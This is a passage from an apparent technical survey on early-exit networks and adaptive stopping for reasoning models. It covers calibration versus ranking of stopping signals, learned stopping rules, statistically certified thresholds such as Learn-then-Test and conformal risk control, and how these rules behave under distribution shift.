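| Always run the whole network | 1,000 | 90% | 4,000 |

Even with perfect knowledge of whether the current answer is right, a rule based on correctness continues on 100 inputs for nothing. On a tight budget, this also costs accuracy. If only 200 inputs can continue, the ideal rule still reaches 90%. A rule that knows only which 300 answers are wrong has to pick 200 of them at random, which corrects about 133 and gives an accuracy of 83%. A confidence rule may do worse still. If the futile inputs have the lowest confidence, they all continue first, leaving room for only 100 of the others, and accuracy is 80%. (A second, lower threshold for giving up would help here.)

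Zheng and Chen measured how often continuing would have corrected a wrong early answer. They had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model reason about 768 multiple-choice questions and cut the reasoning short on 369 of them, when the entropy of a provisional answer was low enough. In 25 of these cases the answer was wrong. When the same reasoning continued to its natural end or to a limit of 1,024 tokens, only two of the 25 answers became right, so stopping early caused very few of the errors, at least within that limit. These were all confident stops, so the result doesn't show how many low-confidence questions the model would still have answered wrongly after more reasoning.

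### Why calibrating every exit is not enough

People often respond to a poor confidence rule by calibrating each exit. Kubaty and colleagues argue that this doesn't reliably improve decisions about when to stop. Calibration is a property of groups of inputs, so their argument starts with how the inputs are grouped.

The strictest version of calibration treats every input as its own group. A classifier that meets this standard outputs the true probability of every label for every input. Each input has only one set of true probabilities, so if every exit met this standard, all of them would give the same output and there would be no reason to run the network past the first. Early exit is useful only because real exits fall short of this standard in different ways.

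In practice, developers group inputs by confidence. The exits can then differ, but calibration doesn't guarantee that later exits are more accurate. Suppose the first exit labels 50 pictures with 90% confidence and gets 45 right, and labels another 50 with 50% confidence and gets 25 right. The second exit labels all 100 with 60% confidence and gets 60 right. Both exits are perfectly calibrated, but accuracy falls from 70% to 60%.

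A later exit is better because its groups subdivide those of the earlier one. For example, the first exit might put 60 pictures of horses and cows in one group because of their outline. If 54 of them are horses, it gives each picture a 90% probability of being a horse. The second exit then splits this group by colour. Of the 50 brown animals, 48 are horses, so it gives them 96%. Of the 10 spotted ones, 6 are horses, so it gives them 60%. The average cross-entropy loss falls from 0.325 to 0.252. If the second exit had used colour but lost the outline information, it could have been just as well calibrated but less accurate.

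Kubaty and colleagues prove this in general. Let $\Phi_m(x)$ be the group of input $x$ at exit $m$, and let $\Delta_m$ be the exit's penalty beyond what even the true probabilities would incur. If both exits are calibrated on their groups and the groups of a later exit $e$ subdivide those of exit $m$, then

$$E[\Delta_m - \Delta_e \mid \Phi_m(x)] = I\big(y;\,\Phi_e(x) \mid \Phi_m(x)\big) \ge 0$$

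The right-hand side is the mutual information, which measures how much information the finer group adds about the label $y$ beyond what the coarser group provides. It is never negative, so the later exit is at least as good on average, though its predictions can still be worse for individual inputs.

The theorem explains what a good network needs, but the researchers have no method for imposing this order on a network. They also write that measuring the groups would be nearly impossible for inputs as complex as pictures.

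### Predicting whether to stop

Kubaty and colleagues instead train a signal to predict the right decision. Their target for exit $m$ is

$$s_m = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if exit } m \text{ is right, or no exit from } m \text{ onwards is right} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A target of 1 means stop. For a network with three exits, it works like this:

| Exit 1 | Exit 2 | Exit 3 | Target at exit 1 | Target at exit 2 |
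|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | wrong | stop | stop |
| wrong | right | wrong | continue | stop |
| wrong | wrong | right | continue | continue |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | stop | stop |

They call the task early-exit failure prediction. In the example with 1,000 inputs, the target at the first exit is "stop" for 800 and "continue" for 200. This matches the ideal rule exactly, but in general the match is only approximate. The target treats a right answer at the next exit the same as one at the last exit, although the next exit takes less computation to reach. It also doesn't account for the risk that continuing turns a right answer into a wrong one, which Zheng and Chen estimate separately.

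The researchers also write the probability that stopping is the right decision as a formula:

$$P(s_m = 1 \mid x) = P(\text{exit } m \text{ right}) + \prod_{e=m}^{M} P(\text{exit } e \text{ wrong})$$

The product treats the exits' errors as independent, although the exits share layers and tend to fail on the same inputs. Suppose each of three exits has a 40% chance of being wrong on a picture. The formula gives 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.664 for the first exit. If the three always fail together, continuing never helps, and the correct value is 0.6 + 0.4 = 1. The formula therefore underestimates how common futile inputs are. This doesn't affect the experiments, because the signal is trained on the exits' actual successes and failures.

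The researchers train a small network, the corrector, at each exit. They first freeze the main network, run held-out pictures through all the exits and record the targets. Each corrector takes as input the five highest class probabilities at its exit and the probabilities that all earlier exits gave to the same five classes. The stopping rule then uses the corrector's output instead of the confidence. In their ResNet-34, the correctors added about 0.001% to the computation.

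### A score for the ordering

A threshold divides inputs by the order the signal puts them in, so a signal can be judged by how well it orders them. The usual measure is the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). For stopping, this is the probability that a randomly chosen input that should stop has a higher signal than a randomly chosen one that should continue, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 1 means the signal separates the two groups perfectly, and 0.5 means it orders them no better than chance. Kubaty and colleagues' early-exit failure prediction (EEFP) score is the AUROC of a signal against the target $s_m$.

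In the example with 1,000 inputs, a signal that is 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones has an AUROC of 1 against correctness but a lower EEFP score. Of the 800 inputs that should stop, 700 rank above all those that should continue, and the other 100, the futile inputs, tie with them. Ties count half, so the score is 0.875 + 0.0625, or about 0.94. If the signal ranks those 100 futile inputs lowest, the score falls to 0.875.

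### Better stopping with worse calibration

Kubaty and colleagues compared three versions of MSDNet on CIFAR-100. The first used ordinary confidence, the second used confidence calibrated by temperature scaling, which divides all of an exit's class scores by one fitted number, and the third used the correctors. The middle columns give accuracy at three levels of average computation, as shares of the full amount:

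| Signal | 25% | 50% | 75% | Calibration error | EEFP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 71.38% | 75.01% | 75.48% | 0.21 | 0.82 |
| Calibrated confidence | 71.92% | 75.30% | 75.46% | 0.02 | 0.83 |
| Corrected | 73.27% | 75.66% | 75.58% | 0.15 | 0.86 |

The corrected network was the most accurate at every level, although its calibration error was more than seven times that of the calibrated one. Calibration error compares the signal with the accuracy of the current answer. The corrector instead estimates whether stopping is right, which it also is for futile inputs, so part of its calibration error is by design. In the example with 1,000 inputs, a perfect corrector would output 0.8 on average at an exit with 70% accuracy.

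The corrector also uses more information than plain confidence, so the new target may not deserve all the credit. An experiment with a ResNet-34 on Tiny ImageNet separates the two by training the same small network to predict correctness instead:

| Signal | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 48.20% | 62.44% | 65.66% |
| Calibrated confidence | 48.91% | 62.98% | 65.73% |
| Small network trained on correctness | 49.12% | 63.49% | 66.58% |
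| Small network trained on the stopping target | 50.67% | 64.06% | 67.03% |

At a quarter of the computation, the stopping target accounts for about 1.6 of the 2.5 points gained. At the two higher levels of computation, most of the gain comes from the small network and its richer inputs.

Predicting improvement helped less in other studies. Zheng and Chen trained a component to estimate corrections minus regressions before the model began to reason, and used it to decide which questions needed reasoning. A simple threshold on the margin between the two most likely answers was 0.39 points more accurate and slightly faster. Song and colleagues trained a stopping component to predict whether the current answer matched the one after the last loop. This training needs no answer key, and the component can stop the model early when more loops would leave a wrong answer unchanged. It clearly beat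 a component trained on correctness with the same data for one of their three models, and performed about as well for the other two.

### The overconfident network that won

In another test, Kubaty and colleagues calibrated MSDNet and then multiplied the fitted temperatures by 0.3, which made it severely overconfident. The overconfident network had a better trade-off between accuracy and computation than the calibrated one, and higher EEFP scores.

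The way they set thresholds helps to explain how this is possible. Like Huang and colleagues, they chose thresholds so that a fixed share of inputs would leave at each exit. If every input's confidence rose but the inputs stayed in the same order of confidence, the threshold would rise too, and the same inputs would leave. Only a change in that order can affect the result, so overconfidence and calibration don't affect it by themselves.

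Temperature scaling does change the order, because confidence after scaling depends on the other classes as well. One of the researchers' examples has two pictures with these probabilities for four classes:

| Picture | Probabilities | Confidence | Confidence at temperature 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45, 0.40, 0.10, 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| B | 0.40, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.77 |

A ranks first before scaling and B ranks first afterwards. At low temperatures, confidence depends mostly on the gap between the top two classes, which is much larger for B. The overconfident network may have performed better because this gap is a better stopping signal than ordinary confidence, so its result doesn't show that overconfidence itself is useful.

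In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) reach a similar conclusion for classifiers that may decline to answer. If recalibration doesn't change how inputs rank by confidence, a classifier that accepts a given share of them will accept the same ones as before. On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling made three networks much better calibrated but hardly improved the ranking. Averaging five separately trained networks improved the ranking most. The Bayesian correction that Meronen and colleagues tested fits this pattern, since on its own it improved calibration but not accuracy.

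### What calibration is good for

Calibration gives a threshold a meaning. Chow's rule turns a penalty of 0.2 into a threshold of 0.8 only if answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Without calibration, the developer has to find the threshold by trial on labelled data, and a threshold of 0.8 may mean something different at every exit. Calibration also lets developers compare models on a common scale. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) uses calibrated confidences to divide inputs between a large and a small model with almost no loss of accuracy.

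Correctness also matters more than futility when errors are serious. In the example with 1,000 inputs, continuing on the futile ones wastes 300 units of computation. If avoiding one error is worth 50 full runs, or 200 units, that waste is equivalent to only 1.5 errors. A signal that avoids the waste but stops too early on two inputs that later exits would have corrected is therefore worse than a rule based on correctness.

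A high score from the corrector also doesn't show that an answer is correct. The ideal rule stops at the first exit on 800 inputs and returns wrong answers for 100 of them. If a person can take over doubtful cases, the system needs a calibrated estimate of correctness to identify them. It can use one signal to decide when to stop and another to decide whether to return the answer.

### Three checks on held-out data

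To check a signal, the developer runs the whole network on labelled inputs not used for training or tuning. At every exit, the program records the signal, the answer and whether that answer is right.

The first check is the ranking score, best computed at each exit on only the inputs that would reach it, since the easier ones have already left. The AUROC against correctness and the EEFP score can both be high because most right answers are easy to recognise. A stricter version uses only the wrong answers and measures how well the signal separates those that later computation corrects from the rest. In the example with 1,000 inputs, a signal that perfectly identifies right answers gets an EEFP score of 0.94 but only 0.5, or chance level, on the stricter version.

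Ranking scores average over all possible thresholds, while a stopping rule uses only one or a few. Rabanser and Papernot cite evidence that a signal with a higher AUROC doesn't always give higher accuracy on the accepted inputs. Networks with equal EEFP scores can also differ in accuracy. For an EfficientNet on ImageNet, Kubaty and colleagues' calibrated and corrected versions both scored 0.76, but the corrected one was 0.8 points more accurate at a quarter of the computation.

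The second check is therefore to plot accuracy against computation and compare the curve with that of a static budget. Song and colleagues construct the static baseline for any average depth by running some requests at one fixed depth and the rest at the next. Stopping at a confidence threshold scored 0.5 and 0.4 points below this baseline on their two four-loop models, and 1.0 point above it on their two-loop model. The baseline is harder to beat with four loops because the second loop brings most of the gain, so a fixed depth of two or three is already efficient.

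Finally, the developer should count the errors among high-confidence stops, and then see how many of them the full run corrects, as Zheng and Chen did. An average over all inputs can hide a serious problem here. The table shows this check for Song and colleagues' 2.6-billion-parameter model. The first two columns of numbers cover the questions on which a confidence threshold of 0.81 stopped the model after one loop, and the last two give the AUROC over all questions and over those it got wrong:

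| Questions | Average confidence | Accuracy | Right from wrong | Corrected later from not corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data used to set the threshold | 95.3% | 94.8% | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| LevBench (familiar and new sources) | 93.0% | 88.2% | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Kev-Transfer (new sources) | 93.3% | 78.9% | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Kev-Breadth (14 new data sets) | 90.0% | 77.1% | 0.70 | 0.49 |

About one confident stop in 19 was wrong on the data used to set the threshold, compared with more than one in five on Kev-Transfer, where average confidence was nearly the same. The last column is close to 0.5 throughout, so even where confidence identified wrong answers well, it was almost useless for finding the ones worth more computation.

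## Setting the threshold so that errors stay below a target

Trying several thresholds on labelled data and keeping the loosest one with an acceptable error rate does not guarantee an acceptable error rate on new inputs. Suppose the limit is 5% and a threshold's true error rate is 6%. On a sample of 500 inputs, that threshold has about a 20% chance of causing 25 errors or fewer, which would meet the limit. A developer who compares many thresholds and prefers the loosest is especially likely to choose one that met the limit by chance.

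Wang, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Thinking*, tuned thresholds for Qwen3-8B on 50 AIME problems, tested them on other AIME problems, and repeated this for 40 random splits. When they accepted any threshold whose error on the 50 tuning problems was within the target, the test error often exceeded the target. When they added a margin for the small sample, the test error stayed below the target.

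A safer procedure has four steps:

1. Choose the error to limit, the highest acceptable rate $\alpha$, and the acceptable chance $\delta$ of exceeding that rate.
2. Hold out labelled inputs, called calibration data, that played no part in training. Run the full network on them and record what each candidate threshold would have returned.
3. Certify a candidate only if it makes so few errors that this would be unlikely with a true rate above $\alpha$.
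4. Deploy the certified candidate that uses the least computation, or the full network if no candidate saves anything.

### Lost-correct risk

Dong and colleagues limit the lost-correct risk $R$, the share of all inputs that full computation answers correctly and early exit answers wrongly. It bounds the fall in accuracy because early exit can also gain correct answers:

$$\text{Acc}_{\text{full}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{early}} = R - P(\text{full wrong, early right}) \le R$$

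Suppose full computation answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly. A stopping rule gets 40 of these wrong, but it also gets 15 questions right that the full run gets wrong. The lost-correct risk is 4%, and accuracy falls by 2.5 percentage points. Stopping early on futile inputs doesn't add to this risk, because the full run gets them wrong too.

The limit is a percentage of all inputs, not just those the full network gets right. If the full network is right on 60% of inputs, a 5% limit allows the rule to lose up to one in twelve of those correct answers.

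### Testing one threshold

*Learn then Test*, by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), treats certification as a hypothesis test. The starting assumption is that the candidate is unsafe, and only sufficiently strong evidence against this assumption certifies it. If the candidate loses $k$ of $n$ calibration questions, the evidence is the probability of losing so few with a true risk of exactly $\alpha$:

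$$p = \Pr[\text{Bin}(n, \alpha) \le k]$$

The candidate passes if $p \le \delta$. A true risk above $\alpha$ would make so few losses even less likely, so ruling out $\alpha$ also rules out any higher risk.

Suppose a single candidate threshold, fixed in advance, is tested on 500 questions with a target risk of 5% and a confidence of 90%. If its true risk were 5%, the expected number of losses would be 25, and the chance of 18 or fewer would be 8.6%. This is below the 10% that 90% confidence allows, so a candidate with 18 losses passes. A candidate with 19 fails, because the chance of 19 or fewer is 12.7%. The highest passing loss rate is therefore 3.6%, well below the target.

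This exact test works because each question is either lost or not. Hoeffding's inequality also covers losses between 0 and 1, such as a partial drop in a summary's score, but it is much cruder:

$$p = e^{-2n(\alpha - k/n)^2}$$

With 500 questions, one loss gives 0.0999, which just passes, and two give 0.12. Angelopoulos and colleagues use a tighter combination of two inequalities, called Hoeffding–Bentkus. The table shows how many losses each test allows at the same target and confidence:

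| Calibration questions | Exact binomial | Hoeffding–Bentkus | Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 18 | 16 | 1 |
| 99 | 1 | 1 | fails even with 0 |

The choice of test can greatly affect how much early exit saves. When Dong and colleagues replaced the exact test with Hoeffding's inequality, the average saving from their learned stopping rule fell from 22.7% to 0.9%.

The 90% is a probability over random draws of the calibration data. If many developers each drew their own sample and ran the test on an unsafe candidate, at most one in ten would certify it. A safe candidate keeps the risk below 5% on average over future questions from the same source, but the risk may be much higher for some kinds of question.

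### Testing many thresholds

A developer usually tests dozens of thresholds, and each unsafe one could pass by luck. If 20 unsafe candidates each had an independent 8.6% chance of passing, at least one would pass 83% of the time. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides $\delta$ by the number of candidates. With 100 candidates, each must pass at the 0.1% level instead of 10%, which lowers the number of losses allowed from 18 to 10.

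Fixed-sequence testing avoids most of this penalty. Before looking at the calibration data, the developer orders the candidates from strictest to loosest. The developer then tests each in turn at the full level $\delta$ and stops at the first failure. The procedure can certify an unsafe candidate only if the first unsafe one in the order passes its test, which happens with probability at most $\delta$.

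Suppose token budgets of 4,000, 3,000, 2,000 and 1,000 lose 4, 11, 17 and 32 of 500 questions. The first three pass, so the developer deploys the 2,000-token budget. If the 3,000-token budget had lost 21 questions, testing would have stopped there, and the developer would have had to use 4,000 tokens even though 2,000 lost only 17.

The testing order affects how much computation the developer can save, but any order fixed in advance keeps the guarantee. The guarantee covers all certified candidates at once, so the developer can use the same calibration data to find the one that uses the least computation. In Dong and colleagues' experiments, replacing fixed-sequence testing with a correction for every threshold lowered the learned rule's average saving from 22.7% to 13.8%.

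### Bounding the average instead

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, offer a weaker guarantee that allows looser thresholds. If $\hat R$ is the average loss on the calibration data and no single loss can exceed $B$, the method picks the loosest threshold for which

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\hat R + \frac{B}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

The second term assigns the worst possible loss to the next, unseen input. For lost answers, $B = 1$ and the condition becomes $(k+1)/(n+1) \le \alpha$. At a 5% target, this allows 24 lost answers in 500 questions and 4 in 99, while the exact test allows 18 and 1.

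The method bounds the expected loss, averaged over both the calibration data and the next input, so an individual calibration set can still produce an unsafe threshold. If each question switches only once from safe to lost as the threshold loosens, and the thresholds are finely spaced, the true risk exceeds 5% for about 47% of calibration sets of 500. Learn-then-Test keeps this share below 10%. In one of Angelopoulos and colleagues' tests, on medical images with a 10% target, the error averaged 9.87% over 1,000 random splits, with a standard deviation of 1.14 points, so many individual splits exceeded the target.

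*Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (Chen and Li, 2026) applies this method to a reasoning model that can withhold its answer. It limits the share of all problems on which the model submits a wrong answer. With a target of 6.5%, Qwen3-8B submitted correct answers to 33.9% of 500 mathematics problems and wrong answers to 7.1%. The small excess over the target is compatible with a bound on the average. But 17% of the submitted answers were wrong, so a user who sees only those would encounter errors far more often than the target suggests.

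Conformal risk control also requires that a question lost at one threshold stays lost at every looser one. Early exit can break this condition. If a provisional answer is right at 500 tokens, wrong at 1,000 and right again at the end, a rule that stops at 1,000 loses the question, while a looser rule that stops at 500 doesn't. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without the condition, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum. They restore the guarantee by counting a question as lost at a threshold if that threshold or any stricter one loses it, but this can make the rule very cautious. Learn-then-Test doesn't require the condition.

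### Risk control for layered networks

Schuster and colleagues used Learn-then-Test to set the exit threshold of their T5 model. *Fast yet Safe* (Jazbec, Timans and colleagues, 2024) extended risk control to image classification and other tasks. Its method limits the difference between the early exit's loss and the full network's. A lost answer counts as +1 and a gained one as −1, so the earlier example with 40 losses and 15 gains has a risk of 2.5% instead of 4%. Without labels, the method uses disagreement with the full network's answer as the loss.

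Four early-exit networks were tested on ImageNet with only 100 calibration pictures and a 5% limit on lost accuracy. On average, they ran about 61% fewer layers with conformal risk control and 46% fewer with a guarantee at 90% confidence. With 1,000 calibration pictures, the stronger guarantee reduced these savings by less.

Limiting damage to a network's probabilities is harder than limiting damage to its labels. When a network labelled every pixel in street scenes, exiting early reduced the average exit depth by 33.7% under a 5% limit on the loss of labelling quality, but by 13.6% under the same limit on the squared error of the probabilities. A system that passes its confidence on to a person or another program may need the limit on probabilities.

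For the 90% guarantee, Jazbec and colleagues compute an upper bound on each threshold's risk and move from strict to loose thresholds until a bound exceeds the target. Their method saved more computation than Schuster and colleagues' version of Learn-then-Test. The search is the same as fixed-sequence testing, so the advantage must come from the tighter bound and from counting gained answers.

Their argument for conformal risk control is less secure. They require only that a stricter threshold not raise the average risk, rather than the risk on each input, and this isn't enough to prove the bound. Suppose each of 100 token budgets loses a different random 10% of questions, while full computation loses none. The average risk never rises as the budgets get longer. With 99 calibration questions, each budget has a 2.5% chance of losing 4 or fewer and passing, so at least one passes about 92%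 of the time. The expected risk is then about 9%, above the 5% target. Real neighbouring thresholds lose mostly the same questions, which probably explains why the measured risk stayed within the target in the experiments.

Two later papers study what can replace the condition on single inputs. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) derives the guarantee from stability, which roughly means that one extra data point hardly affects the chosen threshold. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) shows that the risk can still be controlled if the calibration set is large enough relative to the number of candidate thresholds.

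### Prediction sets that contradict each other

A network can return a set of labels, rather than just one, that contains the right label for, say, 95% of inputs. Conformal prediction does this by choosing a cut-off on calibration data and keeping every label whose score meets it. Conformal risk control generalises this method.

If a developer builds such sets separately at each exit, the sets can contradict each other. The first exit might return {horse, cow} and the second {cow, dog}. Anyone who acted on the first set would have ruled out "dog", which the second set includes. Both exits can still meet the 95% target, because it applies to each exit separately.

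Keeping only the labels that appear in every set so far removes the contradiction, but the 95% guarantee no longer holds. Each exit may exclude the right label for 5% of inputs, and those inputs can differ between exits. After five exits, the remaining labels are guaranteed to include the right one for only 75% of inputs.

*Early-Exit Neural Networks with Nested Prediction Sets* (Jazbec, Forré and colleagues, 2024) adapts the confidence sequences used for repeated sampling. Each label has a running score. At every exit, the method divides the label's average predicted probability by its probability under one random draw of the model, then multiplies the score by the result. It permanently discards a label once its score exceeds 20. If the expected value of the correct label's score stays at 1, Ville's inequality limits the chance of ever discarding that label to 5%.

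The expected value stays at 1 only if the random draw comes from a model that has already been trained on the test input and its true label. Jazbec and colleagues use the model trained without that input, so the 95% holds only approximately. It is least reliable when training data are scarce or the input is unfamiliar. On image classification, their sets never contradicted each other and contained the right label for a high share of inputs, but they were up to about twice as large as ordinary ones. In a small synthetic test, the set often became empty for inputs far from the training data, which can serve as a warning, but the intervals were too narrow for inputs in the gaps between training points.

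### A lower threshold for hopeless questions

To save tokens on questions where confidence never becomes high, *Conformal Thinking* adds a lower threshold at which the model gives up. If this threshold were constant, it would stop only models whose confidence is low or falling. It therefore rises as the model writes more tokens:

$$\lambda_-(t) = l + \frac{u-l}{1+e^{-c(\omega_t - sB)}}$$

Here $\omega_t$ is the number of tokens written, $B$ is the token budget, $l$ and $u$ are the lowest and highest values of the threshold, $c$ sets how steeply the threshold rises, and $s$ sets when it rises. With a budget of 10,000 tokens, $l = 0$, $u = 0.9$, $c = 0.001$ and $s = 0.5$, the threshold is 0.04 after 2,000 tokens, 0.45 after 5,000 and 0.86 after 8,000. A model whose confidence stays at 0.4 can continue at 2,000 tokens but must give up by 5,000.

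Each threshold has its own risk. Stopping at the upper threshold counts as an error if the answer is wrong, even if full reasoning would also have been wrong. The loss from giving up at the lower threshold is the share of provisional answers, from that step to the end of the budget, that would have been right. For example, if the model gives up at step 6 of 10 and only the answers at steps 8, 9 and 10 would have been right, the loss is 3/5.

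Wang and colleagues tested the method on mixtures of questions that Qwen3-8B could and could not solve within its budget. With three solvable questions for every unsolvable one, the upper threshold alone produced most of the savings. With equal numbers, or three unsolvable questions for every solvable one, the upper threshold alone saved little because many questions never reached it. In those mixtures, adding the lower threshold saved tokens at similar accuracy. Most solvable questions stopped at the upper threshold and most unsolvable ones at the lower.

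The guarantee is weaker for the pair of thresholds than for a single threshold. The researchers set the upper threshold first and then the lower, assuming that the lower one won't raise the upper one's risk. They acknowledge that this could fail if the lower threshold stopped more solvable questions than unsolvable ones. They also assume that each risk moves in only one direction as its threshold rises. Testing every pair with Learn-then-Test would avoid both assumptions.

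### A learned rule against a static budget

Dong and colleagues used certification to compare a learned stopping rule with a static budget at the same risk target. They tested 15 combinations of four reasoning models and five benchmarks. They used half the questions for calibration and half for testing, and averaged the results over 50 random splits. Unless noted otherwise, the risk target was 5% at 95% confidence.

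With the learned rule, the model gives a provisional answer at up to 14 points in the trace, rather than only once where the static budget cuts it. At each point, a logistic regression estimates whether stopping is safe, using the number of tokens so far, the answer's confidence and entropy, its agreement with earlier answers, and the frequency of words such as "wait". Stopping is safe if the provisional answer is right or full reasoning would be wrong anyway, so the training target matches the certified risk.

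On average, the static budget saved 20.5% of the tokens and the learned rule 22.7%. The averages hide large differences in both directions:

| Task and model | Static budget: saving | Learned rule: saving | Accuracy, full reasoning | Accuracy, learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen3-32B | 33.6% | 50.6% | 96.8% | 93.9% |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-8B | 13.7% | 25.2% | 92.2% | 89.7% |
| GPQA-Diamond, Qwen3-32B | 4.7% | 19.2% | 63.0% | 62.3% |
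| MATH-500, R1-Qwen-7B | 22.9% | 18.8% | 88.5% | 86.2% |
| MMLU-Pro, R1-Llama-8B | 30.2% | 23.9% | 60.4% | 58.7% |
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-32B | 33.4% | 19.2% | 82.3% | 79.6% |

(MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, and the R1 models are small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1.)

The static budget did well on MMLU-Pro largely because the models answered 18–41% of the questions wrongly even with full reasoning. Cutting the reasoning short on those questions adds no risk, and the static budget does so whenever the reasoning exceeds its length. On GPQA-Diamond, full reasoning is also often wrong, but the static budget had to be long because the Qwen3 models settled on the right answer only after about 5,800 to 7,500 tokens for a tenth of the questions they eventually got right. The learned rule could stop sooner on other questions.

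Rules based on one signal did worse. The researchers certified four of these rules together, based on confidence, entropy, agreement and sudden rises in confidence. The combination saved less than the static budget in 13 of the 15 settings. A signal that is sometimes high on a wrong answer needs a very strict threshold to meet a 5% error target, and a threshold that strict stops few questions early.

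When trained to predict only whether the provisional answer was correct, the same classifier saved 3.6 to 9.7 points less than the safe-to-stop version on GSM8K and MATH-500 with the Qwen3 models. It did better than that version in three other settings.

Which method is better also depends on the risk target. As the target rose from 5% to 20%, the better method changed at least once in 8 of the 15 settings. For Qwen3-32B, the learned rule went from 14.6 points ahead to 3.6 behind on GPQA-Diamond, and from 14.3 points behind to 2.0 ahead on MMLU-Pro.

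### The price of a provisional answer

These savings assume that provisional answers can reuse the reasoning already in the server's memory at no charge. With a commercial API, a developer may have to pay to resend the whole text for each provisional answer, and again to resume the reasoning. Dong and colleagues account for this with a price $p$ per resent token, relative to the price of a token the model writes.

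Suppose a question has a 100-token prompt and full reasoning takes 1,065 tokens. Under the learned rule, the model answers after 0, 128, 256, 384 and 512 tokens of reasoning, then stops. With five tokens per answer, the model writes 537 tokens, but the developer also re-sends 2,948. If a re-sent token costs 0.25 times as much as a written one, which is typical of an interface that doesn't discount repeated text, the total cost equals that of 1,274 written tokens, more than full reasoning. A static budget of 512 tokens needs only one answer and costs the equivalent of 670.

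For the Qwen3 models on GSM8K and MATH-500, the learned rule with 14 checkpoints lost its advantage at prices between 0.026 and 0.079. At 0.25, the static budget was better in all 15 settings. Checking less often helps when re-sending text is expensive, but reduces the savings when it isn't. For Qwen3-32B on GSM8K, using four checkpoints raised the break-even price from 0.079 to 0.34. With two checkpoints, the saving at a price of zero fell from 50.6% to 23.7%.

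The bill can rise much more than the response time. On the researchers' own server, Qwen3-8B with the learned rule took 80% as long as full reasoning on MATH-500, compared with 93% for the static budget. When they switched off the memory of earlier text, the learned rule still took only 4% more time per written token than full reasoning.

A learned rule also needs labelled training questions as well as calibration data. In the settings where it beat the static budget, it had to handle 2,170 to 5,210 requests before it saved as many tokens as generating the full training set had used, not counting labelling. With only 50 training questions, it kept at least three quarters of its advantage in two of seven settings and less than half in four.

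A developer can certify both methods, each with half of $\delta$, and deploy the one that saves more, rather than choosing in advance. With free branching, this saved 23.7% on average, slightly more than using either method everywhere. In most settings, it came within four points of the better method. The exception was Qwen3-32B on GPQA-Diamond, which had only 99 calibration questions. At 95% confidence, the exact test allows one loss in 99, but with half of $\delta$ it allows none. The thresholds that would have saved the most usually had one loss, so the saving fell from 19.2% to 7.6%.

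## Testing the rule on new data and watching it in use

A certified threshold keeps the risk below its target only while the inputs in use resemble the calibration data, because the binomial test behind the certificate assumes that every future question is drawn from the same source as that data.

Suppose a threshold loses 2% of easy questions and 20% of hard ones. If one calibration question in ten is hard, the lost-correct risk is 3.8%, and the threshold will pass certification for a 5% limit if the sample is large enough. If half of the questions in use are hard, the same network and threshold lose 11%. The risk can also rise when the mix stays the same but the signal becomes less reliable, for example because a dirty lens makes labels with 0.9 confidence wrong more often. Both changes are forms of distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a rule was tuned on and those it receives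 in use.

Developers sometimes accept this risk for convenience. *LYNX* (2025) describes a rule for stopping written reasoning that reuses its calibrated threshold on new benchmarks. Strict validity would require calibrating on part of each benchmark, and the paper advises doing this with a small sample when stricter guarantees are needed.

### Moving a rule to another task

To measure how much can go wrong when the task changes, Dong and colleagues certified static budgets and learned rules on one benchmark at the 5% target, then applied them unchanged to another benchmark with the same model. They tested 44 combinations of old and new tasks across four models.

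On the task used for calibration, the average risk was at most 3.4% for the static budget and 3.6% for the learned rule. On a different task, the risk exceeded 5% in 18 of the 44 combinations for each kind of rule. The worst static budget lost 50.8% of the questions and the worst learned rule lost 45.0%.

Most failures came from moving a rule to a task with longer reasoning. The static budget exceeded the target in 17 of these 22 combinations and the learned rule in 16. For example, when Qwen3-8B's rules were moved from GSM8K to MATH-500, the static budget lost 22.6% of the questions and the learned rule 21.6%. On tasks with shorter reasoning, the rules usually stayed within the target but used more tokens than necessary. The static budget saved 6.7% of the tokens, while one calibrated on the new task would have saved 24.3%.

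The learned rule uses the confidence and stability of each answer, but it failed as often as a fixed cut-off. A rule that adapts to each input can still fail if the relation between its signals and the right decision has changed.

Recalibration on questions from the new task brought the average risk below 5% in all 44 combinations, even when the learned rule kept its old classifier. For the Qwen3 models, the learned rule saved 23.1% with the old classifier and 28.2% with a retrained one, compared with 21.1% for the static budget. But for the models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the static budget saved more than the learned rule, even with a retrained classifier.

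Recalibrating a rule to keep risk below 5% with 95% confidence takes at least 59 labelled questions. If the true risk were 5%, the chance of seeing no losses among 59 questions would be $0.95^{59}$ = 4.8%, just low enough to certify the rule. With 25 or 50 questions, the rule can't be certified even if there are no losses, and the developer has to return to full reasoning. Changes in a real service are usually smaller than a move between benchmarks, so these failure rates are probably higher than most developers would see.

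### Noisy, blurred and unfamiliar inputs

Mehra, Seto and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-Exit Models under Common Corruptions*, tested image classifiers on pictures with 15 kinds of damage, including noise, blur, fog and heavy compression. The networks had learned only from clean pictures. The table compares an ordinary ResNet-56 with an early-exit version that uses an ideal rule, which knows the label and stops at the first correct exit:

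| Pictures | Ordinary network: accuracy | Ideal exits: accuracy | Ideal exits: computation used |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | 91.2% | 96.3% | 26% |
| CIFAR-10, damaged | 66.7% | 80.1% | 44% |
| CIFAR-100, clean | 68.9% | 83.6% | 45% |
| CIFAR-100, damaged | 42.2% | 60.3% | 62% |

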